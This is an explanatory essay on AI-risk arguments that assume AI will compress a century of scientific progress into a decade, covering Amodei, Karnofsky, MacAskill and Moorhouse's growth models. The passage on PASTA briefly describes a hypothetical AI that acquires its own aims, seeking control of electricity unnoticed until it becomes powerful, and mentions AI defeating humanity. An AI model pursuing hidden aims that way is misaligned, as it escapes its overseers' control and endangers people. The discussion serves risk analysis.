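# AI-risk arguments that take rapid scientific acceleration as a premise

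## The claim that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade

Several heads of leading artificial intelligence companies forecast that AI will soon make science and technology advance about ten times faster, fitting roughly a century of progress into a decade. They usually present this as good news, citing cures for most diseases, abundant energy and an end to mass poverty. Some writers who worry about advanced AI accept the forecast but reason that a century of new weapons, political upheavals and hard decisions would also arrive in those ten years, leaving governments a tenth of the usual time to respond. Other writers think the forecast is wrong. Still others accept it and conclude that AI should come as soon as possible, because delay would postpone the cures.

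### Amodei's prediction and its limits

The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like if everything goes right with AI.

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects the arrival of such a system to be followed by "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years", which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The prediction covers biology and medicine, and he extends it to neuroscience.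 Read literally, the ranges allow for a speed-up of between five times (50 years in 10) and twenty times (100 years in 5).

Amodei's tenfold figure rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers would find such tools at least ten times as fast. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that the limit is skill rather than slow experiments. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue many at once. Amodei, a former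 biologist, labels all this a guess. His examples are also all successes, so they show that more skilled researchers could have made some discoveries sooner, but not how many more such discoveries there are.

Amodei gives almost as much attention to what would slow AI down. Biological processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments must be done in sequence. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that no amount of intelligence could predict them far ahead. Human laws, habits and governments change slowly, and the laws of physics set fixed limits. Each of these is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits progress however much thinking goes in. Amodei expects these bottlenecks to constrain AI heavily at first, and expects AI to find ways around some of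 them later.

Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical" of a hundred years in one, even though a thousand years in ten is the same average pace as a hundred in one. The difference comes from a fixed delay. Researchers must repeat experiments and redesign hardware some minimum number of times, and a single year is too short for that, whereas a decade is long enough to complete many such sequences of work in parallel.

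Amodei argues that the prediction can survive clinical trials, which seem the most obvious obstacle to it. He says most trials are slow because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months. He thinks the timetable holds if each drug takes about a year and many are in trials at once. He is less sure about economies, where human constraints matter more, and calls growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries a "dream scenario".

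In a footnote to readers who find his vision tame, Amodei says that the pace he describes is probably close to "the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". The most cited optimistic statement of the compression premise already contains the worry that others have since drawn from that premise.

The heads of the two other best-known laboratories have made comparable but looser statements. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, happening "over a decade instead of a century", and added that this was probably an underestimate. He was a little more cautious a year earlier, when Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, quoted him as saying "maybe 10 times faster". Impact has no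 agreed unit, so his comparison is harder to check than Amodei's.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman of OpenAI (2025) wrote that if AI lets researchers do ten years of work in one year, or even in one month, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". He was referring mainly to research on AI itself. A few lines later, he imagines robots that mine, drive trucks and run factories in order to build more robots, and draws the same conclusion about the rate of progress. He expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable".

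### Three speeds and three explosions

Altman's repeated phrase covers two different processes, and a third lies between them. AI systems can become more capable quickly, science and technology in general can advance quickly, and factories, mines and power plants can multiply quickly. Writers on the subject have named an extreme version of each.

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, large rise in AI capability once AI does much of AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could drive one. In the *software feedback loop*, AI improves the algorithms and data used to make AI, and the resulting better AI improves them further, without more hardware. In the second loop, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more chips. The loops differ in how long each round takes. Training a new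 leading model takes about three months, getting a new kind of chip into production and making a stock of it takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

Whether a loop speeds up or slows down depends on its returns to research effort. If doubling the effort more than doubles the performance of the resulting AI, that AI supplies more than twice the effort for the next doubling, which therefore comes sooner than the last. If doubling the effort yields less than a doubling, progress jumps when AI takes over the work and then slows. Davidson and colleagues think the software loop alone has about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration, and all three loops together about a 90 per cent chance. Those figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the real odds are lower.

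A *technology explosion* is a large, sustained increase in the rate of technological progress across many fields. The term comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, and their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the fullest argument that a century of progress in a decade is likely. The compression premise is a claim about how fast such an explosion would be. It depends on AI being able to do research, and on research being limited more by a shortage of researchers than by equipment, experiments or permission.

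An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth of physical production once AI and robots replace most human labour in making things. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three possible stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through cameras and headsets, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories, and the number of robots doubles roughly every year. The third, which may never happen, involves very small self-copying machines. Davidson and Hadshar call their estimates rough. They expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, because a company can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it is trained, but needs years to manufacture millions of robots even after perfecting the design.

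An industrial explosion can happen without new scientific discoveries or AI that improves itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, but no other new technology and no AI self-improvement. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy with the production methods of 2017 could double its output about every year, because it could build its own workers. Starting from today's economy, which has few robots and a shortage of the machines that make them, the first doubling would take several years. Binder says current AI systems are not close to the level this requires.

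A technology explosion does not require the software feedback loop. In a post introducing their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress in a decade still follows if that loop never starts and computing power soon stops growing, provided that AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Conversely, AI could become far more capable than any human scientist while drug development continued at roughly its old pace. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but keeps this in a footnote because he thinks bottlenecks outside AI will decide how fast other sciences move. Davidson and Hadshar add that some technologies may have to wait for the industrial explosion to supply experimental equipment.

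People who argue about the compression premise often overlook these gaps. A steep rise in language models' abilities is good evidence about AI capability but much weaker evidence about how soon a vaccine will finish its trial or a steelworks will open.

### Who said it first

The idea is older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit that condition, though a book excerpt on Bookmate includes it. In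 a line at the head of organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good also wrote that human survival depends on the "early construction" of such a machine.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge took up the theme at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He asked whether people could steer events so that they would survive. He also linked his prediction to a broader claim that accelerating technological progress had been the central feature of the twentieth century. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought a more optimistic version to a large readership, predicting human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

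The figure of ten also predates the promises. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of researchers published in January 2024, included a question about an argument, attributed to "some people", that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The organisers had asked this question since 2016, and in each round the typical answer gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent took such an acceleration seriously but did not expect it overall. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk, argued in a series of essays that AI able to automate science could make this the most important century in history.

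Company leaders turned the forecast into a public promise only after all this. Amodei's essay came out in October 2024, and Windows Central reported at the end of that year that Altman foresaw a tenfold surge in breakthroughs, so that each year would be like a decade. People who worried about AI were making versions of the claim decades before the present companies existed, so the complaint that risk writers have merely adopted the industry's claims is only partly right about the history.

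When Forethought, the research organisation behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's work, announced the paper, it credited Amodei for the phrase "country of geniuses" and wrote that such a workforce could deliver a hundred years of technological progress in under ten. The paper's conclusion also quotes the phrase. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the description of the workforce from Amodei, but derive the century of progress from their own estimates of growing research effort. The two forecasts also favour different fields. Amodei's tenfold figure applies to biology and medicine, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest speed-up in work that runs on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and name drug development as an area where progress would be less explosive. The announcement could easily lead readers to think that Amodei had predicted more than he did.

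### Asserting, supposing and holding to account

Writers who warn about AI put the premise to work in different ways, and each way leaves them with something different to defend.

Some writers assert that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade. In its announcement, Forethought describes a hundred years of developments in ten and then states, "This is in fact what we should expect to see." The paper more cautiously calls this outcome likely if companies keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down. Hassabis also asserts the premise, and in the Stanford conversation he used it to urge economists and philosophers to start preparing, so the industry's critics are not the only ones who argue this way. Anyone who asserts the premise should give evidence for it, since the warning loses much of its force if research fails to speed up.

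Others argue conditionally. Binder asks what happens to the economy *if* AI comes to do the cognitive work that humans do, and answers without claiming to know when it will. Amodei also uses this form in a later essay about dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where, in skybrian's excerpt, he asks readers to suppose that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared around 2027. A conditional argument commits its author only to the claim that the conclusion follows from the premise. A sceptic about AI can fully accept that claim and remain unworried, because the urgency of the conclusion depends on how likely the premise is.

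A writer can also argue from what opponents have already conceded. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Altman's essay passage by passage and objects that it tries to persuade readers all will be fine when the default is plainly the reverse. The method suits that essay because Altman grants that superintelligence is close, that whole classes of jobs will go away, and that the alignment problem still has to be solved. Amodei's footnote about turbulence would work equally well. Such an argument does not need to prove that progress will accelerate, because the opponent already accepts that premise. But it will not persuade anyone who does not accept the premise, including the economists whose scepticism Hassabis complained of at Stanford.

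A single writer may do all three within a few pages, which makes it hard for readers to tell how much of the warning depends on the forecast being true. Accepting the forecast could help or harm the case for caution. A critic who accepts it can argue with AI developers from a shared premise and point to dangers that would seem remote at the ordinary pace of invention. But the critic also tells the public that the companies are about to deliver what they promise, and gives everyone who wants the cures sooner a reason to hurry.

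## Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century

Karnofsky published his "most important century" series on his blog, Cold Takes, in the second half of 2021, three years before Amodei's essay. He had already co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In the acknowledgements of his summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he credits a huge amount of his thinking to three people, including Amodei. So the best-known optimistic forecast, Amodei's, partly shares its origins with Karnofsky's early warning.

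Karnofsky argues that technology could eventually support a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. He thinks AI able to automate research could bring that future within decades, and that such AI will more likely than not arrive this century. He concludes that people alive today may influence everything that follows, and that they are not ready to do it well. He has in mind a much greater acceleration than a tenfold speed-up, with the world economy doubling every year or even every month.

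Karnofsky distinguishes two senses of "most important" in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the weaker sense, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, and so the last in which they can shape what replaces them. In the stronger sense, this century also determines the character of a civilisation that fills the galaxy. He thinks that if AI that automates research arrives, the weaker claim has at least a 50 per cent chance of being true and the stronger at least 25 per cent.

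### Why today's growth cannot last

Karnofsky's case begins with economic history. In *This Can't Go On*, he supposes that the world economy keeps growing at 2 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. He calculates that the Milky Way has about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, using a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion suns, and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could bring in more atoms from outside the galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support roughly six economies the size of today's.

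Some readers replied that an economy can grow in value without using more matter, since people can always invent better experiences. Karnofsky answers in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with assumptions that strongly favour their view. He supposes that one blissful second is worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year, that a person could have a full year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having that year. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would still exceed that total in about 9,150 years. Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only a little more than a century earlier. He says he never meant this as a mathematical proof that such growth is impossible, but it does make indefinite growth at today's rate very hard to believe in.

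Karnofsky lists three alternatives to steady growth: stagnation, in which growth fades; explosion, in which it speeds up until it meets physical limits; and collapse, in which a catastrophe ends it. The calculation does not favour any of them, and it doesn't give a date, because growth could continue at 2 per cent for another thousand years and then fade without coming near the limit. Some readers told Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years. He replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to see the present as an observer billions of years old would, for whom today's growth has only just started. That is a reason to expect change eventually, but not a reason to expect it this century.

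Karnofsky bases his case for an explosion soon on the longer record, in which economic growth sped up over thousands of years. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to that record, and it reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman warned that the model cannot fully accommodate an event as sudden as the Industrial Revolution, and economists dispute whether the data show steady acceleration or a few distinct eras. Growth has also held roughly constant for about two centuries, so anyone who expects the acceleration to resume has to explain why it stopped.

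### Copyable researchers

Karnofsky's explanation is a shortage of new people. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children, and extra output made people wealthier instead of more numerous. In *The Duplicator*, he asks what would happen if a machine could instantly copy adults, including their skills and memories.

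In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods. Every ten units pay for one more copy of a person, and new ideas raise each person's output by 5 per cent a year. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, a rise of 15.5 per cent. If the yearly gain from ideas stays at 5 per cent, output rises by 16.0 per cent in the third year and 16.6 per cent in the fourth. The growth rate keeps rising because each worker can pay for more copies than before. A footnote adds the condition that the supply of researchers must grow faster than new ideas become harder to find.

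Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (August 2021) introduced the term PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Because PASTA would be software, it could be copied easily, unlike human researchers. It could be one system or many. Some might write papers or design experiments, others might judge whether the results were original and correct, and "manager" systems might allocate the work. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence, since a system could automate research without matching people at everything else. Even if PASTA were only as good as humans at finding cheaper ways to produce more PASTA, it would restart the feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people,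 with AI systems taking the place of additional people.

The word "all" matters because if AI did nine-tenths of the research and people had to do the rest, the supply of people would still limit progress. In the first of two posts titled *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) named full automation as the weakest point in the series. He accepted that he could have said more about how complete the automation has to be.

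### A distant future brought near

In a guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this acceleration the central point of the series and concludes that the stranger risks from AI cannot wait until society has dealt with the familiar ones. His main example of a strange technology is "digital people", conscious minds that run as software and that anyone with the right computers could copy, speed up or reset. Digital people might follow within years of PASTA, though most people who think they are possible consider them too far off to discuss.

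PASTA could also have aims of its own. Developers train systems by trial and error and understand little of what goes on inside them. Karnofsky imagines one that earns rewards whenever its work gives it control of more electricity, and so comes to pursue electricity for its own sake, with nobody noticing until it is powerful. An explosion of technology could then put new weapons in its reach. (He has argued separately that AI could defeat humanity without any scientific explosion.)

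The stronger claim, about billions of years, depends on lock-in. In the second of the two posts, from November 2021, Karnofsky asks why no dictator has kept a society unchanged permanently. Rulers die, new generations hold new values, governments cannot watch everyone, and droughts and shortages disrupt plans. Advanced technology could weaken each of these causes of change. A ruler who existed as software would not have to age, and a government whose citizens ran on computers it controlled could monitor them completely and restore an earlier copy whenever something changed.

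War and rivalry between societies are harder to remove, but Karnofsky suggests that they too might end, because whoever built PASTA a few months early could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead. That requires progress hundreds of times faster than normal. At the pace of a century in a decade, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress, which is an advantage but not enough to secure permanent control of the galaxy. This route to lock-in therefore needs much faster progress than the compression premise assumes. Karnofsky concedes that his discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy", but says that most of his case holds without it, since this could still be the last century in which humans are in charge.

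### The odds in 2021 and the burden of proof

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gave more than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. By "transformative" he meant powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and he had PASTA specifically in mind. Multiplying two-thirds by his later conditional odds gives about a one in three chance that this is the "most important century" in the weaker sense, and one in six in the stronger sense.

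Many people first respond that so large a claim needs overwhelming evidence, and Karnofsky says this was his own reaction for years. He answers by asking what someone should expect before looking at AI in any detail. One report from Open Philanthropy estimated an 8 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100, using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had spent and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The field was only about 65 years old and investment was rising fast, so the coming decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

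Karnofsky describes these figures as not much lower than his own. That is fair for 2036, but his estimate for 2060 is almost four times as high. The difference came mainly from a method that compared the computing needed to train AI with estimates based on human brains and on evolution. Karnofsky discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, also produced that work.

He also responds to the objection that people have always overhyped AI. He says expectations were too high between 1956 and 1973, but that later optimism was mostly about narrow commercial programs, so forecasts like his have not failed repeatedly. In 2021 he said that no established field studied the question, so there was no expert consensus for him to contradict or rely on. He does think the lack of any economic speed-up was a good reason to doubt very early dates, meaning 2036 or earlier.

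### Caution and competition

In the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky says the premise supports two nearly opposite answers about what to do, which he calls the "caution" and "competition" frames.

In Karnofsky's "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building PASTA too fast. He ranks AI with its own aims as the worst result, followed by a world in which rival powers race to multiply and expand. The best result would be enough agreement between countries to postpone irreversible steps while people work out what future they want. This frame therefore favours safety research, slower investment and better relations between the major powers. In the "competition" frame, who gets PASTA first matters most, because that government or company would make many of the decisions afterwards. This favours speeding up whichever country or laboratory one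 trusts, and often a more hostile foreign policy.

The choice depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that failure to do this would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent, while others put it above 95. He took both frames seriously but feared that competition would attract more support than it deserved, because helping the good side win is exciting and often profitable, and because people are too sure which side is good. In a later post on Cold Takes, he described how a warning can backfire when a friend who understands that AI will be powerful, but not yet why it is dangerous, decides to help build it first.

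His position has since combined the two. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 after he had joined Anthropic, he scored humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten and said that, other things equal, he would like progress to slow. But he still wanted Anthropic to stay competitive. He argued that many developers do not want to slow down, so if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, progress would slow only slightly and the outcome would be worse on balance. He had allowed for this in the 2021 post, where he noted that a cautious person might favour moving quickly if a clear lead would provide more time later.

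### The hinge-of-history objection

MacAskill made the most developed philosophical objection before he took up the compression premise himself. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he examines the claim that people today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given sum directly instead of investing it. The answer affects whether to give now or save, since money earning 5 per cent above inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

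If civilisation spreads to the stars, a trillion trillion people may be yet to come. Before considering any evidence, a person's chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would be one in a hundred million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false. The result of a well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance is only about three times likelier if the treatment works than if it doesn't. MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy", because people should suspect reasoning that puts them at the centre of history, just as they should suspect that a pack of cards dealt in perfect order was never shuffled.

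Karnofsky replies that the starting odds should be much higher. Human civilisation is about 10,000 years old and has already explored its solar system, so he thinks it reasonable to give a 10 per cent chance that it begins settling the galaxy within the next hundred centuries. That makes the odds for any one of those centuries about one in a thousand. The evidence about AI then has to raise the odds by a factor of roughly a hundred, compared with ten million from MacAskill's starting point. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the starting odds.

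Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raises a different objection, that MacAskill's definition assumes humanity survives to fill the galaxy, whereas people who call this a decisive time usually mean that it might not. Averaging over possible futures, including short ones, gives a very different result. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the odds that a person alive today is among the million most influential people from now on are at least one in 77,000. For a whole generation, which is closer to Karnofsky's subject, the same assumption gives odds of at least one in ten, because no later generation could be more influential than the last one. This argument helps only someone who already takes near-term extinction seriously, and the last generation would not necessarily be able to prevent extinction.

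MacAskill's second argument is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival. That person would have done better to pass money on to us, and our successors may be better placed than we are. Mogensen answers that this argument depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. For example, MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count shaping a society's values as direct spending.

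MacAskill accepts that rapid growth is the strongest argument against his view. He uses the same galaxy calculation, which he credits to the economist Robin Hanson, and agrees that a society is more likely to reach an invention that decides its future when inventions come quickly. But this could be true of any century in the next few thousand years, so Karnofsky's case for the present one depends on his forecast that AI will soon automate research. A century of progress in a decade would strain governments even if some later century mattered more. By 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse were arguing that such a decade is likely.

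## How MacAskill and Moorhouse derive a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches its forecast in two steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast the world's research effort would grow once AI systems contribute as much of it as people do. They then use an equation from growth economics to convert that effort into years of technological progress. They give their numbers, so readers can test how much each one matters. Most could be wrong by a wide margin without affecting the conclusion, but a large error in the assumption about how far thinking can replace experiments could change it.

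### Counting AI researchers

The estimate begins with trends as they stood in early 2025. The computation used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. (This figure is uncertain; the research institute Epoch AI gives a range of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024.) Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these trends raise "effective training compute" more than tenfold a year, as if developers had kept their old methods and bought ten times the hardware.

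Two further trends concern running trained models. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The hardware available for running models, or inference compute, was growing about 2.5-fold a year. A developer who kept ability constant could therefore run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies each year, an increase of 2,400 per cent. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, which is the ratio of these two growth rates.

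MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the 25-fold figure an underestimate. It leaves out improvements made to a model after its main training, which Anthropic informally estimated at another threefold a year. It also assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies, when they could instead run fewer, smarter ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write in their main text that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model, but one of their footnotes includes a calculation in which halving that cost takes four times the effective training compute. On that basis, a tenfold yearly increase in effective training compute would make models only about three times cheaper to run each year, and the number of copies would grow about eightfold. The fall in prices supports the higher growth rate implied by the main text, and even eightfold growth is far above 4 per cent.

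Fast growth matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore start counting from parity, the point at which AI adds as much research effort as doubling the number of human researchers would. There are about ten million human researchers. If AI began with the equivalent of 100,000, it would match them in about 17 months at 25-fold annual growth, or just under three years at fivefold annual growth.

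MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. Their evidence is mostly from tests. Within 18 months, for example, the best models went from little better than guessing to outscoring experts on a set of PhD-level science questions. The website text of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that such scores do not show that a model is close to replacing a researcher, and that larger training runs may bring smaller improvements than before. These doubts affect the date of parity more than what follows it, because the decade in the forecast begins soon after parity, whenever that comes. The forecast also allows for a lag of a few years before the extra research leads to new technology.

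In their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity just as a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing, and no software feedback loop starts. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and inference compute doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold (10^7) over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, the feedback loop does start, and effort grows 25-fold a year, reaching about 10^14 times its starting level by the end of the decade.

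The conservative scenario makes cautious assumptions about hardware but not about algorithms. In a separate projection for the decade from 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that algorithms improve as training compute grows, with a 10,000-fold increase in compute accompanied by a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. In the conservative scenario, training compute does not grow, yet efficiency rises 10,000-fold. A large new workforce of AI researchers might account for the difference. If algorithms did not improve, research effort would only double each year along with the hardware, a thousandfold rise over the decade.

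### From research effort to years of progress

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use what economists call an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much a country produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

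Lambda (λ) reflects duplication among researchers working at the same time, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. Beta (β) reflects people's tendency to find the easiest ideas first, which economists call "fishing out". Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed a value for λ and then estimated β to fit the historical record. Some of the apparent duplication may come from recruiting less able people as research expands. Copies of an AI model would not have that problem, so λ could be closer to 1 for them.

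At present, the extra researchers hired each year make up for ideas becoming harder to find, so technology grows at a steady rate equal to λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. With effort growing at 4 per cent a year, that gives 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. After a century at that rate, technology reaches about 3.5 times its original level. A century in a decade means the same rise in ten years, which requires growth of 12.5 per cent a year.

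Because some research effort duplicates other work, speeding up progress tenfold takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Ideas then also become harder to find ten times as fast, so effort must grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 to keep up the pace. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by about 29, and 21.5 × 29 is roughly 620. A 620-fold increase in research effort would therefore produce a century of progress in a decade, if the first 21.5-fold jump happened at once.

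A gradual rise in research effort must be larger than a sudden one, because the early years contribute little. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow about 100 per cent a year, or roughly a thousandfold over the decade. An exact solution of their equation, with effort rising steadily from its present level, gives about 120 per cent a year and 2,700-fold. Their conservative scenario still far exceeds this. They calculate that ten million times the effort would raise the level of technology about 50-fold, equal to more than three hundred years of ordinary progress. The exact solution gives 33-fold and about 280 years.

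Ten million times the research effort yields only three centuries of progress in a decade because ideas become so much harder to find. For the same reason, large errors in the estimate of effort have a limited effect on the result. If effort rose 10,000-fold instead, the decade would still contain about 125 years of progress. With the footnote's less favourable relation between training and running costs, it would contain about 175 years. If hardware grew but algorithms did not improve, it would contain about 80 years, which is eight times the normal pace.

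### Allowing for equipment and waiting

The calculation so far counts only the thinking that goes into research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs physical work, equipment and experiments, some of which cannot be hurried. In a footnote they divide research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical inputs, P, and combine them as C^0.7 × P^0.3, a Cobb-Douglas function. The 0.7 comes from US data in which wages make up about 70 per cent of spending on research and development.

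If physical inputs do not grow at all, a tenfold speed-up requires about 80 times the cognitive effort instead of 21.5 times, and sustaining it requires that effort to grow by 57 per cent a year instead of 40. Over the decade, cognitive effort would have to grow about 7,400-fold. In the main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse round their earlier requirement to a thousandfold and add another factor of ten for physical obstacles, making 10,000-fold. That extra factor is about the right size if the Cobb-Douglas function is right.

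They then compare this 10,000 with a "ten billion-fold" increase in AI research capability, which they expect even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. But their table gives 10^7, or ten million, for this conservative scenario, and growing fivefold a year for ten years also gives about ten million. Their conclusion still holds, but the increase exceeds 10,000 by a factor of a thousand rather than a million.

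MacAskill and Moorhouse's second claim, that a century of progress would still follow if AI capabilities grew less than half as fast as in the conservative scenario, is less secure. Half as many factors of ten would mean about 3,200-fold growth. That is enough if progress depends only on thinking, but not after their own allowance for physical obstacles.

In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if research can't be divided among ever more workers. A growing population of AI researchers might finish all the work that can run in parallel, then mostly wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. To represent this, they make the rate of progress rise with the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount. They also drop the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Ten million times the effort then produces growth of 19.6 per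 cent a year, compared with a normal 1.5. That is above the tenfold mark, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once ideas again become harder to find.

Even 19.6 per cent growth is generous, because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade, after all the extra effort has arrived. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6 per cent over the ten years, which amounts to some 70 years of progress, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

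MacAskill and Moorhouse credit this point to the economist Phil Trammell, who has since developed it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can always at least double its output, because a second factory can repeat what the first one does. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since the world needs only one copy of an idea. Trammell argues that models of technological development have left out the ability to divide work, coordinate it and put the results back together. Bloom and colleagues assumed an exponent of 0.75 for a period in which research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year, and that exponent may not hold for a ten-million-fold increase.

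### If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments

The Cobb-Douglas function is convenient for the forecast because a tenfold increase in thinking always raises total research effort fivefold, however few laboratories there are. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another, and in a Cobb-Douglas function it is 1. If it is lower, the scarcer input limits the result more and more, and no amount of the plentiful one can make up for it.

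MacAskill and Moorhouse do not work through a lower elasticity, but their other numbers make it easy to do so. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the shares remain 70 and 30 per cent. Measuring both inputs relative to their present levels, research effort becomes

S = 1 ÷ (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

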